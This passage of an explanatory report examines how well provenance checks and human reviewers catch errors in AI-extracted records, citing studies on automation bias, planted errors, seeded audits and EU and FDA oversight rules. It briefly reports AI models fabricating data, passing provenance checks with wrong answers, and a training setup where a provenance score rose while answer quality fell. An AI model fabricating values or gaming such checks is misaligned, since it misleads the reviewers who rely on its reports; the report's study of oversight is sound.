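The quotation label is also weaker for scanned documents. Babaiha and colleagues point out that a match isn't sufficient evidence when the text came from optical character recognition. If the software misread 45 as 46, the model could copy "46 days" from the converted text and pass the exact-match check. Showing the relevant part of the page image beside the quotation would let the reviewer catch the error.

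### When a summary drops a qualification

Summaries are hard to check because they are meant to leave things out. Suppose the contract's clause was "45 days from receipt of a correct invoice". A model might shorten this to "payment within 45 days", which is accurate but omits when the 45 days begin. If the charge for the third unit is a mistake, the supplier hasn't yet sent a correct invoice, and the 45 days may not have started.

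Babaiha and colleagues describe the same kind of error in medical research, where a model can report a result for one subgroup of patients as though it applied to everyone in the study. The number would still match the source exactly. An entailment model given the full passage might detect the error, but only if it treats the omission of the subgroup as a change in meaning.

The simplest protection is to keep the original wording of short clauses that set conditions. For longer passages, the record can include the full source text with the summary, so that a reviewer can check the source for words such as "unless", "only" and "provided that". Software could highlight those words, but it would miss a condition in a separate definitions clause.

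### When an AI's earlier output becomes a source

Suppose that in January a model generated the note "Supplier's payment term is 30 days" from one of the supplier's invoices, and an employee saved the note in the supplier file. In March, the model quotes the note. The software finds the exact words at the stated location and labels the statement a quotation. The reviewer now sees two sources for 30 days, the invoice and the supplier file, and one for 45. But the note only repeats the payment term on an earlier invoice, so it adds no independent evidence of what the two firms agreed.

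Provenance can expose this if the note has its own record. In PROV, the note is an entity whose history shows that a model produced it from an invoice. Software can follow the links back until it reaches a document that came from outside the system, then count the independent sources. Moghaddam's design also accepts evidence only from authorized kinds of source, so a firm could allow signed contracts and exclude notes written by a model.

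Neither method works once someone pastes the note into an email, because the note's history isn't copied with it. The firm would need to label AI-written text when it enters the files and keep the label wherever the text goes. A reviewer's approval shouldn't remove the label. An approved inference is more reliable than an unchecked one, but it is still an inference, and the next reviewer may have a contract that the first didn't see.

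### When the provenance is valid and the answer is wrong

*TRACER* shows that answers with complete provenance can still be wrong fairly often. After training, 93.6% of the agent's answers had provenance that passed every check, but only 78.2% of its answers were correct. Even if every correct answer passed, at least 15% of all answers passed the checks but were wrong.

Some of those answers may have relied on a tool that returned a wrong result. For others, the judge may have accepted an inference that didn't follow, or the automatic scoring may have rejected a correct answer. The paper doesn't break down the errors by cause.

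Provenance can improve while answers get worse, so a firm that tracks only a provenance score could mistake a decline for progress. GenProve's training rewarded the model for matching the wording of reference answers and for giving the right provenance. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for wording, the provenance score rose from 51 to 60, but a measure of how closely the answers matched the reference answers fell from 42 to 25.

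Wei and colleagues warn that detailed provenance may lead users to trust an answer too much, or to think the model considered all the relevant evidence. Labels that describe only what the software checked could reduce that risk. For example, the label beside the 30-day term could be "matches invoice, page 1" instead of "verified", which suggests that payment is due in 30 days.

### Whether reviewers use the extra detail

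The rebuilt invoice record has twelve statements with seven fields each, or 84 entries, for a decision that should take a few minutes. A user study suggests that this much detail could change how people feel about an AI system without changing what they do.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that splits an LLM's answer and its source papers into separate claims. It matches the two sets and shows which of the answer's claims have support. It also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. For the invented invoice, this list could include the contract's 45-day term if the contract was among the documents and the software identified the term as relevant.

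The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each had to improve two texts of about 300 words that an LLM had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, an ordinary interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence. The order of the two interfaces varied between participants.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Clear difference? |
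|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |

People trusted the LLM less after using PaperTrail, but they left about as much of its text unchanged. With ordinary citations, those who trusted the LLM more also tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was close to zero (0.06), so the lower trust doesn't seem to have affected how much they edited.

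The reliance score measures how much of the text people changed, ignoring common words such as "the". It doesn't measure whether they corrected errors. Someone who found the only false number in 300 words and fixed it would score close to 1, about the same as someone who checked nothing. The study therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find mistakes.

The conditions were also difficult. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each text, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time, and one described the responses as "excruciatingly slow". Another found the screen cluttered, with panels that showed only a line or two at a time. Participants might behave differently with a faster version that had a simpler screen.

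The final sample was probably more attentive than most users, because the researchers could exclude careless participants, which a firm can't do with its clerks. Of the 38 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded 12 whose data they considered invalid, for example because they had rushed through the tasks without using the interface or had entered gibberish. Some said that the delays had kept them from engaging with the information.

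Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing a simple cue first and the full detail on request. For the invoice, the system could store all 84 entries for an auditor and show the reviewer only the decisions, in messages like the one that replaced the 0.95. The due-date message would also need to include the assumption that both dates are counted from 3 March.

This display depends on the software labelling inferences correctly, since an inference mislabelled as a quotation would stay hidden. Occasionally checking a random sample of the hidden statements would show how often that happens.

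## How many errors human review catches

Reviewers may miss an error even when it is clearly displayed. A firm can describe a reviewer, like any other detector, by a hit rate (the share of wrong records the reviewer catches), a false-alarm rate (the share of correct records the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects) and the time the review takes, usually in minutes per record.

In the earlier example, 942 records passed the automatic rules and 60 of them were wrong. If a reviewer reads all 942 and catches 50% of the errors, 30 remain. False alarms also matter because most of the records are correct. If the same reviewer wrongly changed 2% of the 882 correct records, the review would remove 30 errors and add about 18.

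### Checking an AI's values against a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the invoice case, in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and asked whether the value was correct. The table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen. The researchers wrote the "AI" values themselves and scored seven answers per person, four of them about wrong values.

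| Error in the AI's value | Workers who caught it | Similar error on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as confused digits | 82% | 1,480 as the total instead of 1,840 |
| Real number from the wrong row or year | About 77% | The unit price, 480, as the total |
| Number that the task's rules exclude | 31% | A due date based on the wrong payment term |

Workers missed nearly a fifth of the mistyped numbers even with the right number in view. The rule errors were much harder to catch, presumably because the AI's number was in the table and looked like an answer. Workers also rejected correct values. One table required them to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted its correct value.

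Half the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer values as a result. They caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the study's statistical models, although Beck and colleagues present the drop in rejections as a harmful shortcut. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75.

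Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had expressed scepticism in an earlier survey caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Hiring for scepticism is difficult, but a firm can avoid telling reviewers that the system is nearly always right.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This goes further than inattention, since a clerk might read the contract's 45-day term and still accept the software's date of 2 April, assuming there was a reason for it.

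Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists viewed mammograms and rated them with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

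These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare it with performance under correct suggestions rather than with unaided work. If a radiologist would have read half the mammograms correctly alone, part of the gap reflects how much correct suggestions improved the radiologist's accuracy.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had each taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.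 Only half of the first group's recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare with.

Editing a draft is a slightly different task from agreeing or disagreeing with a result, because the reviewer first has to notice the error. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary-care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four drafts contained planted errors, and at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the wrong drafts without any edits.

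### Reading for plausibility or comparing with the source

A reviewer who reads only the output can catch an impossible date but not a wrong but plausible total such as 1,480. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people about false statements from LLMs. Most of those who had noticed any said they recognized them by poor content quality. People can't report errors that looked fine to them, so the survey gives little evidence of how many they missed.

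*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates how much access to the source helps a reviewer, although its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked short company briefs, some of which contained a planted error, and could look up lines in the companies' financial statements. The experiment varied the number of look-ups for sets of 25 defective briefs.

| Look-ups allowed | Planted errors caught |
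|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

A capable model caught no errors without the source. The first look-up helped the most, because the model picked the defective line about twice as often as it would have by chance. For the invoice, this suggests that a reviewer with time for only one comparison should check the field most likely to be wrong, but that only comparing every field would be safe.

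People's on-screen behaviour gives some indication of which kind of reading they are doing. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the behaviour of 77 people doing three tasks with an LLM that gave planted misinformation. One task was to summarize an article they had in front of them. Those who kept less of the misinformation tended to read the task material first and edit what they pasted. On a trip-planning task, those who kept more of it often pasted whole paragraphs unchanged. These are correlations, so making everyone scroll through the invoice first might not help. A log of whether the reviewer opened the contract would still be useful, since someone who didn't open it can't have compared the payment terms.

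A reviewer who starts from the record and compares each value with the source will miss facts that the record leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. A clerk could similarly confirm every value in a record and never ask about a delivery note that the record doesn't mention. Starting from the documents, or from a list of what each payment needs, would help reviewers catch such omissions.

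### Verified extraction in real projects

Most of these experiments used planted errors. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) instead followed six real systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. In one process, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did all the work. For 9,341 data items from 63 studies, adjudicators checked both versions against the publications without knowing which process had produced which version.

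| | AI with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The error types and times come from Gartlehner (2025), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk on the same project. The AI-assisted process was faster and at least as accurate, a better result than the experiments on automation bias might suggest, and the models were much older than today's. But the figures don't show what share of Claude's errors the verifiers caught. If 20% of Claude's output was wrong before verification, they caught more than half of the errors, but if 10% was wrong, they caught only about a tenth. The fabricated items are the most worrying, because a verifier who looked for each value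 in the publication should have found that these weren't there.

A firm can avoid this gap in its own figures by saving the model's record before anyone edits it. It can then count the errors before and after review on a sample with known answers.

### Rare errors and short deadlines

Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, and a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to keep looking. Errors were common in the experiments above, with more than half of the scored values wrong in Beck and colleagues' test and 30% of the later suggestions wrong in the mammogram study. They can be much rarer in ordinary use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by LLMs, of which 1.47% contained invented material. A reviewer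 who caught 80% of the errors in a test where they were common might catch a much smaller share when errors are that rare.

Checking less when errors are rare can be reasonable. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer was told to count each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600 minutes) were defective. The reviewer checked more when it learned that errors were more frequent, although it didn't follow the calculated optimum exactly.

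People don't catch everything, so the calculation for a human reviewer needs the hit rate. Review saves time overall if

*e* × *h* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the share of records that are wrong, *h* the hit rate, *L* the cost of an error that escapes and *c* the cost of checking one record. Suppose an escaped error takes three hours to put right and a check takes five minutes. For the 942 records, the left side is 6.4% × 50% × 180, or about 5.7 minutes, so reviewing all of them is just worthwhile.

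Evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when time was short. The paper had too little usable data for its planned statistical tests, so this difference could be noise. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with less time stayed closer to the AI's suggestion. In their own study, workers spent as long on wrong values as on right ones, about 55 seconds, which suggests that they did not slow down because a value looked odd.

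### Reviewing only the least confident fifth

If the firm can't review every record, it can sort the 942 records by confidence score and review the lowest fifth, or 188 records. If these contain 36 of the 60 errors and the reviewer, with more time for each record, catches 70% of them, the review finds about 25 errors and leaves 35. A full review that catches 50% of errors would leave 30, but the reviewer would have to read five times as many records.

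The shorter review may even do better once false alarms are counted. If a reviewer wrongly changed 2% of correct records, the full review would damage about 18 records, but the shorter one would damage only three among the 188. That would leave 48 wrong records after the full review and 38 after the shorter one. The two reviews break even at a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. This assumes that each false alarm puts a wrong value into the record. If the reviewer only sends a query to a colleague, the harm is mostly delay.

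The saving depends on how many of the 60 errors have low confidence scores. The next table changes only that number and keeps the hit rate at 70%.

| Errors among the 188 reviewed | Caught | Left in all 942 | Error rate in the 754 unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25 | 35 | 3.2% |
| 12 | 8 | 52 | 6.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 56 | 7.2% |

If the reviewed fifth contains 12 errors, the score is no better than picking records at random. If it contains six, errors are concentrated in records with high confidence scores, and the firm would catch more by reviewing the fifth with the highest scores. The second case could occur if the model consistently repeated most of its errors, as it may with the wrong due date.

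The firm sees only the errors that reviewers find. If reviewers miss more errors and the number found drops from 25 to four, the firm could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

A good warning seems to help people direct their attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the gain could have come from either.

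### Sampling the records that nobody flagged

The firm has to check a random sample of the 754 unreviewed records to find out which row of the table applies to it. Records picked because they look suspicious would not be representative of the 754.

A sample of 100 would contain about three errors in the first row and six in the second, a difference that chance could easily hide. A sample of 300 would contain about 10 or 19, which is usually enough to tell the two rows apart. A firm that doesn't have time to check 300 at once could check ten a day and add up the results, as long as the model and the mix of invoices stay the same.

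The audit also has to be more thorough than ordinary review. If auditors, like ordinary reviewers, caught only 50% of errors, they would measure a true error rate of 6.4% as 3.2%, and the firm would conclude that its confidence score was working. Because the audit covers only a sample, it is practical to open every document and have two people agree on the value of each field.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unflagged cases in a simulation of US food-assistance payments. It compares reviewing only the cases that AI flags with a combined approach that also gives some unflagged cases an ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met the target with AI flags alone and 27 with the combined approach, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. These results depend on the simulation's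 assumptions and are not observed savings.

### Procedures that might raise the hit rate

The reviewer could work out the due date from the documents before seeing the model's answer. That answer then can't shape the reviewer's first judgement, but it can still replace it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their minds. The paper reports that members of the US public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, at a rate of 3.9%. The cadets were no more willing than the public to accept good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, when the pathologists changed their minds, they corrected 29 wrong judgements and replaced 38 correct ones with wrong ones.

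Neither set of figures shows how the same people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer from the start. Better evidence comes from research on data extraction without AI, for which Gartlehner's talk gives error ranges of 34–36% for one person working alone, 16–24% when a second person verifies the first one's work, and 14–16% when two people extract the data independently. The ranges come from different studies, so the small advantage of independent work over verification may not be real. Judging before seeing the AI's answer also gives up most of the time the AI saves, which is a reason to reserve it for fields like the due date, where a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept.

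**Double review.** Two reviewers who each catch half of the 60 errors would leave 15 if their misses were independent, but 30 if they always missed the same ones. *EviStreams* (2026), a system for extracting medical data, has two people check every AI-extracted value against a quotation from the source and a third resolve disagreements. However, the first two see the same AI value, and Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people can overstate quality when the same suggestion has influenced them all.

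Two reviewers can estimate the total number of errors from how many they both find. If each finds 30 and 15 are the same, the estimate is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. If there really are 60 errors but the reviewers have 25 in common because both find the easy ones, the estimate falls to 36. They have found 35 different errors, so they would think one was left when there were really 25.

Different kinds of reviewer should overlap less in the errors they catch. In Litvak's test, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when systems are combined.

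A firm can measure a reviewer's hit rate directly by slipping records with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic did this with planted commands, and testers approved most of them. If the reviewer catches 25 of 50 seeded errors, the true hit rate is probably between 36% and 64%. The firm can then estimate the total number of real errors by dividing the number found by the hit rate, so 30 real errors found at a 50% hit rate suggests 60 in all.

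The seeds have to resemble the real errors. If the firm seeded only swapped digits and reviewers caught 82% of them, it would estimate 37 errors in total, with seven remaining instead of 30. The software also has to remove every seeded record before payment. Seeding makes errors more common, so it should keep reviewers more alert, but none of these studies tested that.

Rotating reviewers or tasks during the day is meant to limit fatigue, but the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is a reason to try shorter sessions but doesn't show that people recover after switching to another task. A firm could test this cheaply by comparing the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch early and late in a shift, with and without a change of task.

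**Recording corrections by cause.** *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted research reviews, recommends logging which fields the AI filled in and what people changed, but does not show that logging reduces errors. The firm would benefit by acting on the logs. For example, if many corrections concern payment terms, it can add a rule that compares the invoice with the contract instead of relying on reviewers to notice mismatches.

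Such a log is biased towards errors that people find easily. At Beck and colleagues' detection rates, it would include 82 of 100 mistyped numbers but only 31 of 100 rule errors. The firm might conclude that typing was the main problem, even though both kinds of error were equally common and reviewers had missed most of the rule errors.

### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

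These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary invoice approval is not among the listed uses.

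The US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. The guidance interprets a law under which software that makes recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

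Both rules concern what a reviewer is able to do, and neither sets a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. The trained physicians in Pakistan could consult other resources, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The American test would still reveal that the invented record doesn't cite the contract.
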